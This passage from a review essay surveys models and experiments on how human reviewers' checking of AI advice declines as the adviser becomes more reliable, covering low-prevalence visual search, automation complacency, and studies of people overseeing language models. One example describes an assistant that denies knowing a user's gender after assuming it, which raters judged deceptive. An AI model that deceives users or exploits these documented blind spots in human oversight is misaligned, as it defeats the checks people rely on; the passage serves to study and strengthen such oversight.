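The peak also depends on how quickly extra checking catches errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can delegate a task to an AI and then decide how much to check. In its illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure, and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. If doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2.5, catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. If checking effort *s* reduces the worker's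 payoff by *s* and catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2*s*) of errors, the worker stops checking completely once the error rate falls to 1/16, or 6.25%.

With those numbers, escaped errors never rise as the advice improves. They equal √*p*/4 while the worker still checks and *p* once the worker stops. Huang and colleagues also mention an exponential detection curve. If it is 1 − exp(−2*s*), which makes the first bit of effort as productive as before, escaped errors stay at 6.25% until the worker stops checking.

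| Adviser's error rate | Escaped errors, catch rate proportional to effort | Escaped errors, exponential curve | Escaped errors, 1 − 1/(1 + 2*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 6.25% | 11.2% |
| 15% | 3.75% | 6.25% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 6.25% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 1% | 1% |

The stakes differ between the columns, so only their trends can be compared. The catch rate falls in all three, but the number of escaped errors rises and then falls in one, stays level and then falls in another, and falls throughout in the third. The fact that a rational reviewer checks less is therefore not enough to show that a better adviser does more harm. Showing that would require measuring how the catch rate responds to effort in the work concerned. The rise in the straight-line case occurs partly because checking starts out perfect.

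### Overrating the adviser

These reviewers know exactly how often the adviser is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when they do not. A worker with *C* units of time spends *t*₀ setting up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then spends *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The AI fails with probability exp(−*αs*), where *s* is its scale and *α* measures how much scale improves its performance on this kind of task. The review leaves a share exp(−*t*) of failures uncorrected, so the number of successful projects is

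(1 − exp(−*αs* − *t*)) × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀).

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Qi and Wang prove that if the worker knows *α*, a larger AI never reduces the number of successes. Their scaling paradox arises when the worker overrates *α* by more than a factor that depends on *t*₀. Successes then fall over a range of scales and at some point drop below what the worker would achieve without useful AI. If the worker instead underrates the AI, each review takes too long. Successes still rise with scale but stay below what a worker with accurate beliefs would achieve.

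For example, suppose a worker has 1,000 ten-minute units, or about a month, and each project takes *t*₀ = 9 units (90 minutes) to set up. Without useful AI, the worker does best to spend about 25 minutes on each project after setup, which allows 87 projects, of which 80 succeed. Now suppose an AI is right 68% of the time, but the worker thinks it is right 90% of the time. In this model, a review is not worth the time if the failure rate is 1/(1 + *t*₀) or lower, which is 10% here, so the worker stops reviewing. The worker then attempts 111 projects, of which 76 succeed and 35 fail. With accurate beliefs about the same AI, the worker would have had 89 successes and nine failures.

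When a worker judges the AI's accuracy correctly, better AI does not reduce the number of successes, but it can still raise the failure rate. At the worker's best choice, the share of projects that fail is 1/(*t* + *t*₀ + 1), which rises as the worker shortens the review. In the example, it goes from 8% without useful AI to 10% with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Successes rise from 80 to 100 a month, and failures from 7 to 11. Qi and Wang give a failed project a value of zero, which leaves out any damage it does. If a failure does more than about five times as much harm as a success does good, the better AI makes the month's results worse overall, even though the worker has judged it correctly.

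Qi and Wang give three reasons why experience may not correct a false belief. Decision-makers often learn whether the AI was right only when they followed it. Its performance also varies between tasks, and new models arrive faster than people can learn the weaknesses of the old ones.

### Keeping the skill

A reviewer who wants to check the AI's advice also needs the skill to do so. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a worker who is less productive than the AI but takes over when it fails, which happens with probability *π*. The employer sends a share *h* of the work through the worker and leaves the rest to the AI. In each period the worker learns in proportion to *φhπ*(1 − *π*) and loses skill in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*)(1 − *π*), where *φ* and *γ* are the rates of learning and skill loss. The learning term includes *π* because the worker practices independently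 when the AI fails, and 1 − *π* because the worker learns from the AI's useful output when it works.

Skill holds steady when the two are equal. The factor 1 − *π* cancels, leaving *φhπ* = *γ*(1 − *h*), or

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

A more reliable AI gives people fewer occasions to practise, so each one must offset more of the skill they lose while the AI works. If *φ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.05, people must work 33% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 83% when it fails 1% of the time. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, takes the formula behind these figures from Singh and colleagues and calls it the reliability paradox. He puts the requirement at about 75% in software development and 92% in radiology, but he placed his inputs roughly from published evidence rather than estimating them.

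The employer's incentive changes in the opposite direction. In Singh and colleagues' basic model, where workers cannot change jobs, the firm pays for skill only because it will need someone when the AI fails, so it involves people less if it expects fewer failures. Competition for workers can change this, since people may prefer jobs that build skills they can take elsewhere, but it can also discourage a firm from training staff who may leave.

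The steep rise from 33% to 83% depends on the assumption that checking correct output teaches nothing. Bauer relaxes it by letting a correct case teach a fraction *κ* as much as a failure. The requirement becomes *γ*/(*φ*(*κ* + *π*(1 − *κ*)) + *γ*). With the same *φ* and *γ*, the results are:

| *κ* | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 1% of the time | AI fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
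| 0 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The requirement still rises for every *κ* below 1, as Bauer points out, but even *κ* = 0.1 removes most of the increase. The formula's practical importance therefore depends on *κ*, which nobody has measured. Bauer expects it to be low, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment shows that wrong suggestions mislead people, but it doesn't show that people learn nothing by checking correct ones. An employer can also set some cases aside for people to work without the AI. If people learn as much from each of these cases as from a failure, the last row applies, and about one case in twenty is enough.

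Singh and colleagues' model also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed and that the worker then steps in, but an adviser's error can look like a correct answer. The formula therefore applies to checking only if people who can do the task themselves are also better at spotting someone else's mistakes in it. That is plausible, and Singh and colleagues cite a study in which programmers who had relied on AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. They also cite a fall in unassisted detection among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, although Bauer notes that other researchers dispute what caused it.

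Lost skill and lost incentive reinforce each other. In the bonus example, let the catch rate be *ae*, where *a* measures skill. The reviewer then chooses *e* = *apR* and catches a share *a*²*pR* of errors, so halving skill cuts the catch rate to a quarter of its previous value. At an error rate of 10%, the catch rate falls from 50% to 12.5%, and escaped errors rise from 5% to 8.75% of outputs.

### Duty, liability and reputation

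Few radiologists or lawyers check their work only for a bonus. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that depends on the norm. A professional who mainly wants to avoid harming a client loses the incentive to check, just as one who wants a bonus does, because a check seldom prevents any harm. A professional who thinks it wrong to sign a document unread gets some satisfaction from reading it even when it contains no error. If that satisfaction is worth 0.3 per unit of effort, the reviewer in the bonus example chooses *e* = 0.3 + *pR*. Effort no longer falls to zero, and escaped errors peak at 2.45% of outputs instead of 5%.

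In Huang and colleagues' model, liability is the loss from failure. Raising it delays the point at which people stop checking, but they still stop eventually. If the worker in the earlier example loses 12 from a failure instead of 6, they stop checking when the error rate falls to 4% instead of 6.25%.

Liability weakens the impossibility theorems because they assume that payments cannot be negative. If the reviewer pays a fine *L* for each escaped error on top of losing the bonus, effort is *p*(*R* + *L*). Keeping effort at 0.5 requires a fine of 45 when the error rate is 1% and 495 when it is 0.1%. The fine is 11 times as large, but the reviewer pays it about a tenth as often, so the expected fine stays near 0.25 per answer. Liability can therefore sustain effort at a limited average cost as long as the reviewer can pay the fine and the injured party can prove fault. Bauer sets the chance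 of proving fault at 50% for legal research and 25% for social work, so the fines would need to be two and four times as large, respectively. He also notes that English and American courts can strike down agreed damages far above the actual loss.

Reputation can work like a very large fine, since one notorious mistake may end a career. It works less well as an everyday incentive, because careful and careless reviewers look more alike as the adviser improves. If the adviser errs 20% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything passes about 20 errors in every 100 answers, while one who catches four-fifths of the errors passes about four. If the adviser errs 1% of the time, the reviewer who approves everything passes one error per 100 answers on average, and passes none in 37% of such batches.

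### When it is right to check less

A reviewer who spends less effort on checking can use it for something else. In the bonus example, let each escaped error do damage *D*, measured in the same units as effort. Damage and effort per answer then total *pD*(1 − *e*) + *e*²/2, leaving out the bonus because it only moves money from one person to another. This total is lowest when *e* = *pD*. A reviewer whose personal stake *R* equals *D* therefore chooses the amount of checking that minimizes the total, including when that amount falls.

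With *R* and *D* both at 5, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises escaped errors from zero to 5% of outputs, but the sum of effort and damage falls from 0.5 to 0.375 per answer because the effort saved outweighs the added damage. The sum would rise only if an escaped error did more than 7.5 of damage, which is one and a half times the reviewer's stake. For an adviser with a 1% error rate to be worse than the one with 20%, an escaped error would have to do more than ten times as much damage as the reviewer's stake. That can easily happen where patients or the public bear the damage, and is less likely where reviewers bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

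It also matters whether the reviewer can tell where the errors will be. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that companies benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the adviser with a 10% error rate makes all its errors in one recognisable fifth of cases, where it is wrong half the time. With a bonus of 5, the reviewer makes full effort on that fifth and none on the rest. Average effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the reviewer catches every error.

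## Experiments on noticing rare failures

A reviewer paid for accuracy has less reason to check when errors become rare. Experiments suggest that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the reward stays the same. Many of these experiments use visual search, in which people look through pictures for a particular object, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. The experimenter can change the target's prevalence, which is the share of pictures that contain it, without changing what it looks like. When an AI adviser improves, however, both the number of its errors and what they look like may change.

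### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the displays contained one, they missed 30%. In a run of 4,000 displays at that prevalence, they missed 41%.

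People missed many of the rarest targets even when they also had common ones to find. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare targets in the same series, people missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. A reviewer who often corrects an AI adviser's arithmetic might likewise overlook the one court case it invented.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists replications with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions. In older experiments on vigilance, the target appeared only briefly, so a person could miss it by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in visual search, the image stays until the person chooses to move on. Reading an AI's answer is closer to visual search.

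Experts at work miss rare targets too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

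The laboratory and the clinic differed in prevalence, but also in that the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses. They could not vary prevalence within either setting, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

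*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) studied even rarer targets, using data from a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated luggage scans. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million searches and 78 kinds of item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. However, the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

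Mitroff and Biggs also note that a particular sign of a problem can be much rarer than the problem. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Similarly, an adviser can make one kind of error far less often than it makes errors overall.

### Stopping early or deciding not to flag

People may miss a rare target because they stop searching before they reach it, or because they see it and decide it is probably nothing. Asking reviewers of AI advice to report their doubts could therefore reveal false sentences that they doubted but accepted, though not those they never read.

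The two explanations predict different error patterns. If people only become more reluctant to flag, their ability to discriminate (*d′*) stays the same. But if they leave part of the picture unsearched, *d′* falls because they lose hits without a matching fall in false alarms.

The mammography figures suggest that both the threshold for calling an image abnormal and the ability to tell normal and abnormal images apart differed between the laboratory and the clinic. False positives were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, while misses were 12% and 30%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. If only the threshold had moved, the same fall in false positives would have raised misses to only about 17%. The sample was too small to be sure of this, and the difference in false positives could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues also cite a laboratory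 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to tell the two kinds of image apart.

Eye-tracking studies give more direct evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews such studies and reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to reach the target, and are less likely to recognise it after looking straight at it. Shorter searches therefore explain only part of why people miss rare targets more often.

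Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. When 10% of the displays contained a T, students who searched longer before deciding that there was none were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). This does not show that slowing everyone down would help, and forced delays failed to improve detection in earlier experiments that the paper describes. In that series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. They also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target.

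Another suggestion was that people notice the rare target but press the "absent" button out of habit. In one experiment, letting people correct their last answer eliminated the effect. Peltier and Becker report that later studies, including their own, did not reproduce this result.

People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched about 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the statistical model that best predicted misses used only mind wandering, not prevalence.

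Several of Dewis and colleagues' models fitted almost equally well, so they conclude more cautiously that prevalence probably also has a direct effect. Their timing data support this conclusion. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds wandered, so mind wandering cannot explain why people end their searches sooner when targets are rare.

### A field experiment on labelling rare cells

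Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that several people taking a majority vote can overlook rare errors more often than one person would. They first reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. The experimenters told students what share of the images were blasts and gave them no feedback during the main task.

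Students missed a larger share of blasts as blasts became rarer. When 10% of the images were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Combining seven students' judgements by majority vote reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence it increased the share of blasts missed.

The reason is that a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do. If each person recognises a blast with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three people is right with probability

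*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is below *p* whenever *p* is below 0.5. With seven people who each miss 30% of blasts, the majority misses about 13%. With seven who each miss 60%, it misses 71%.

A different voting rule would reduce the number of missed blasts. If one vote out of seven were enough to flag an image, people who each missed 60% of blasts would together miss only about 3%, provided their errors were independent. But this rule would also produce more false alarms. If each person wrongly flagged 5% of normal cells, the group would flag 30% of them.

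Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a blast. The experimenters mixed in images with known answers, which made up a third of the total, and used them to give users feedback. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some users and 50% for others. The higher figure raised the share of blasts among all the images only from 20% to 30%. The experimenters also asked some users for a yes or no answer and others for a probability.

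When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. Balanced feedback led to fewer misses and more false alarms, so it shifted users' threshold for calling a cell a blast even though the unlabelled images were the same.

Asking for probabilities helped once the experimenters combined several users' answers. A majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts in the 20% feedback condition, and averaging nine probabilities gave a much lower miss rate. Epping and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities with the formula

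ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*,

where *p* is the original probability and *f* the adjusted one. They chose *α* and *β* to fit the images with known answers. For example, if *α* and *β* are both 1, a probability of 35% becomes 59%, which moves the image from "probably normal" to "probably a blast".

Adjusting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. When the experimenters also adjusted the group's average, the group missed only about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of normal cells. Before that second adjustment, roughly three-quarters of the images with a group average between 29% and 43% were blasts. People had noticed something suspicious about these images, but a 50% cut-off discarded that information.

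The misses also carried over to AI models that Epping and colleagues trained on the labels. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly less than the share missed in the labels.

These remedies worked on a single yes-or-no judgement about a small image, with blasts in a fifth of the unlabelled images. A reviewer reading a long report by an AI adviser may not notice the wrong sentence, and adjusting probabilities cannot reveal an error that the reviewer never suspected.

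### Watching automation that seldom fails

People do the work themselves in a search task, whereas someone who supervises automation has to notice when a system that normally does the work has failed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability.

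That experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, though it is often used as evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment that varied the level of reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

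Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual one. Eye-tracking studies support this, since people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. Moving the display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. This shift of attention matters for AI advisers because companies often introduce them so that staff can do other work at the same time.

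Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability, again with people who flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays. High reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance got worse as people gained experience with the system. They also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions, which is closer to using a mature product than experiments with failures every few minutes.

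Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Near-Perfect Automation*. Their 73 participants spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds that made only two mistakes. The automation overlooked one target and reported another that was not there. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the overlooked target, while 67% identified the false report.

A supervisor can examine a false report, but an overlooked target produces no alert, so the supervisor has to be watching the feed itself to catch it. Omissions in written reasoning are hard to detect for much the same reason.

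Participants' trust increased if they missed the failures and decreased if they detected them. Overlooking an adviser's mistakes may thus increase a person's trust in it, which helps explain how the mistaken beliefs in Qi and Wang's model could persist. The experiment shows that people often miss rare failures, but it cannot show how much of this was due to rarity, because every participant watched nearly perfect feeds.

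### Evidence against a simple decline

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people detected failures at different levels of reliability. Ninety-six people supervised three displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and detected mostly the same share of failures on all three. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a heavier workload.

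If the catch rate stays constant, an increase in reliability from 70% to 95% cuts undetected failures to a sixth. But each participant watched all three displays at the same time and divided attention about equally between them. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this even split as trust in the system as a whole. The result shows that people don't necessarily adjust their monitoring to each display. Someone who works for months with a single, highly reliable adviser might still come to monitor it less.

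Other research finds that people follow reliable automation too little. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise studies in which people relied more on an aid as its reliability increased, but fell further short of the reliance that would have given the best results. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an aid advised people how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. The aid was right 87% of the time, but people followed it only 71% of the time.

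People can reject more advice without catching more errors. If an aid for choosing between left and right is 87% reliable, someone who always follows it will be right 87% of the time, while someone who rejects 29% of its advice at random will be right only about 66% of the time. In the ship experiment, people followed 89% of recommendations to turn right but only 63% of recommendations to turn left, which went against a rule they had learned. Their choices depended partly on whether the advice matched the rule.

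Expectations may contribute to this distrust. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that people who expect automation to be perfect can overreact to its mistakes. They cite an experiment in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time. People told to expect 60% or 75% reliability underestimated its reliability, while those told to expect 90% judged it more accurately. They also cite a study in which people working with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

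People can rely too little on an aid and still miss its failures. After seeing it make an obvious mistake, they may reject its good advice for a while and still overlook its next subtle error. If visible mistakes became rarer, people could accept more of the aid's correct advice but also scrutinise its incorrect advice less. An experiment that reports only how often people follow an aid cannot separate these effects.

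### When the system does more of the work

Newer AI systems often make fewer mistakes and take over more of a task. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for the amount of work a system takes over. An aid that only diagnoses a problem has a lower degree of automation than one that also recommends what to do.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in normal operation and their workload tended to be lower, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems seemed most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. If so, a program that recommends a treatment would be riskier to supervise than an equally accurate one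 that summarises the patient's records.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute that this trade-off applies to complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. Such operators have long training, procedures and equipment that most laboratory volunteers lack. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect.

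The dispute has not settled how well skilled professionals cope with highly automated systems. It is also about giving a system more of the work, such as choosing actions, which is different from making it more accurate. A developer could make either change without the other. If a new product makes both, a lower catch rate does not show which one was responsible.

### What rarity alone can do

In the search experiments, misses increased much less than prevalence fell. The number of missed targets in every 1,000 pictures therefore went down.

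| Experiment | Prevalence | Share of targets missed | Missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 12% | 60 |
| Evans and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 3 |

These are fiftyfold falls in prevalence. Few advisers improve that much from one version to the next, and a smaller improvement could have a different effect. Suppose a reviewer misses 8% of errors when 1% of answers are wrong, and the catch rate falls by 40 percentage points with each tenfold reduction in errors. This follows the logarithmic pattern in the luggage game, although the 40 points are only an illustration. Halving the error rate would then raise the number of missed errors from 8 to 10 per 10,000 answers. The number would return to 8 at a quarter of the original error rate and fall to about 5 at a tenth.

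More generally, if the catch rate falls by *B* with each tenfold reduction in errors, escaped errors increase as the adviser improves only while the reviewer misses less than *B*/ln 10 of the errors, or about 17% in this example. Rarity alone can therefore cancel out an improvement only if checking worked very well before the improvement.

All of these calculations assume that the errors themselves stay the same. A tool in one of Wolfe and colleagues' displays looks the same whether tools are rare or common, and the radiologists read the same 50 cancers in both settings. This isolates the effect of rarity, but it also means the experiments cannot measure what happens when an improved adviser makes errors that look more like correct answers.

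The two effects might simply add up, or they might reinforce each other. A reviewer who expects few errors may still notice an absurd one at a glance but no longer read carefully enough to find a subtle one. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would need to show reviewers errors from both an older and a newer system, each at high and low prevalence.

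## Experiments on people checking language models

A language model's errors can change between versions and often come with reasons to believe them, unlike the targets in search experiments. Several recent experiments measure how well people cope with such errors, but few vary how common the errors are.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each question alone, three others answered it with one kind of AI assistance, and another three with a second kind. The researchers compared the most common answer in each group of three with the answers of two models working alone, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6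 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

One kind of assistance showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short argument for each but without Sonnet's confidence in them. The other kind split the question into subtasks. Gemini answered each subtask several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Then it either split the question further or combined the answers into a draft for the rater to review.

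| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet got about 1,370 of the questions wrong. People working alone answered about 500 of those correctly, while people with candidate answers got only about 280 right.

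Seeing alternatives seldom helped raters recognise a wrong leading answer, although Shi and colleagues had hoped it would. In the deception test, when Sonnet's leading answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. People also often had little to do in the subtasks. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of them.

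In one conversation, a user asked about the risk of eating disorders in their demographic group, and the assistant's answer assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. When raters were shown candidate answers, including an argument that the denial was truthful, two of three said it was not deceptive.

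These results could mean that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just less willing to disagree with the model. Signal detection theory can roughly separate the two if we count any answer that differs from the model's as flagging an error. With subtasks, the hit rate fell from 36% to 22% and the false-alarm rate from about 22% to 11%, so *d′* stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 and people just agreed with the model more. With candidate answers, *d′* fell from about 0.38 to 0.16, so people also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calculation understates the hit rates, because a group can disagree with a wrong model and still be wrong.

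### Errors in common

People are useful checkers partly because they make different mistakes from a model. To measure the overlap, Shi and colleagues used the correlation *φ* between two sources' errors. If the sources are wrong on shares *a* and *b* of questions, and both are wrong on a share *j*, then

*φ* = (*j* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The correlation between two sources' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sources are wrong on exactly the same questions. On the 3,163 questions held back for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between unassisted people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

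Gemini and the groups of three people were about equally accurate overall, at roughly 65%, but Gemini was right on only 24% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while the groups were right on 37%. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, both figures would have been about 65%. An AI verifier can therefore be as accurate as human verifiers and still catch fewer of another model's errors.

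Assistance removed this advantage. The percentages for all 3,957 questions imply that the correlation between people's errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to 0.62 with candidate answers and to 0.68 with subtasks. Both correlations with assistance are slightly higher than the correlation between the two models.

Even when people work without assistance and make different mistakes from the model, their answers help only if someone knows when to trust them over the model's. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing, but on average these did 0.3 points worse than the better source alone. A model's confidence was an unreliable guide. In 39 cases where the robot should have refused an instruction and people would have corrected Sonnet, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all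 five times it was asked.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that assistance caused the differences between their groups. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the effects of the method and the model cannot be separated. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models working alone could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters sometimes saw worse advice than the answers used for comparison. This may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those sets.

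The researchers also chose questions that models found difficult. They used only tests on which a model scored below 70% in screening, and rejected, for example, a test of finding hidden backdoors in code on which it scored 95.8%. This gave them many errors to study, since the models were wrong on about a third of the questions. The study therefore shows how people handle frequent errors on hard questions, and the result could be different for the occasional error of an adviser that is nearly always right.

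### Which displays mislead people

The effect of assistance depends on what people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a judgement. The researchers compared nine ways of displaying this material against no assistance, using different people for each. They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60% of the time on these.

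When the fact-checker was wrong, people working alone were right 61.5% of the time. People were significantly less accurate when they saw its judgement together with its reasoning or its confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations. On the sentences the fact-checker got right, seeing only this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the conclusion was wrong. If so, showing only the evidence may not protect people when the quotations are misleading.

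Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. People became much more accurate when the model was right and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance because people gained so little when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues use the word only when assistance makes people less accurate than they would be alone, which Xu and colleagues did not find.

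| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement (Jain and colleagues) | +15 points | significant fall |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +10.7 points | −12.6 points |
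| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +17.5 points | −10.8 points |

The figures from Shi and colleagues are for individual raters, averaged across the sets of questions, so they differ from the group results above. The difference between the results with two and three candidate answers probably has little to do with the number of answers. People in Xu and colleagues' experiment were right only 28.4% of the time without help, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The model was also unsure about the questions in that experiment, whereas the later study included many that it answered confidently but incorrectly.

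Overall accuracy is a poor measure for choosing between displays, and it becomes a worse one as the adviser improves. If a display raises people's accuracy by *g* points when the adviser is right and lowers it by *l* points when the adviser is wrong, it raises overall accuracy whenever the adviser's error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). For the display of three candidate answers, that threshold is 10.7/(10.7 + 12.6), or 46%. If the same effects held for an adviser with a 1% error rate, the display would raise overall accuracy by about 10.5 points and look like a success. But people would catch fewer of the adviser's errors with the display, and they could have got the same benefit by simply accepting the advice.

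The best display can also change as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with more practised raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and the display showing reasoning, judgement and confidence made people less accurate than they were without assistance.

### Advice chosen to be wrong

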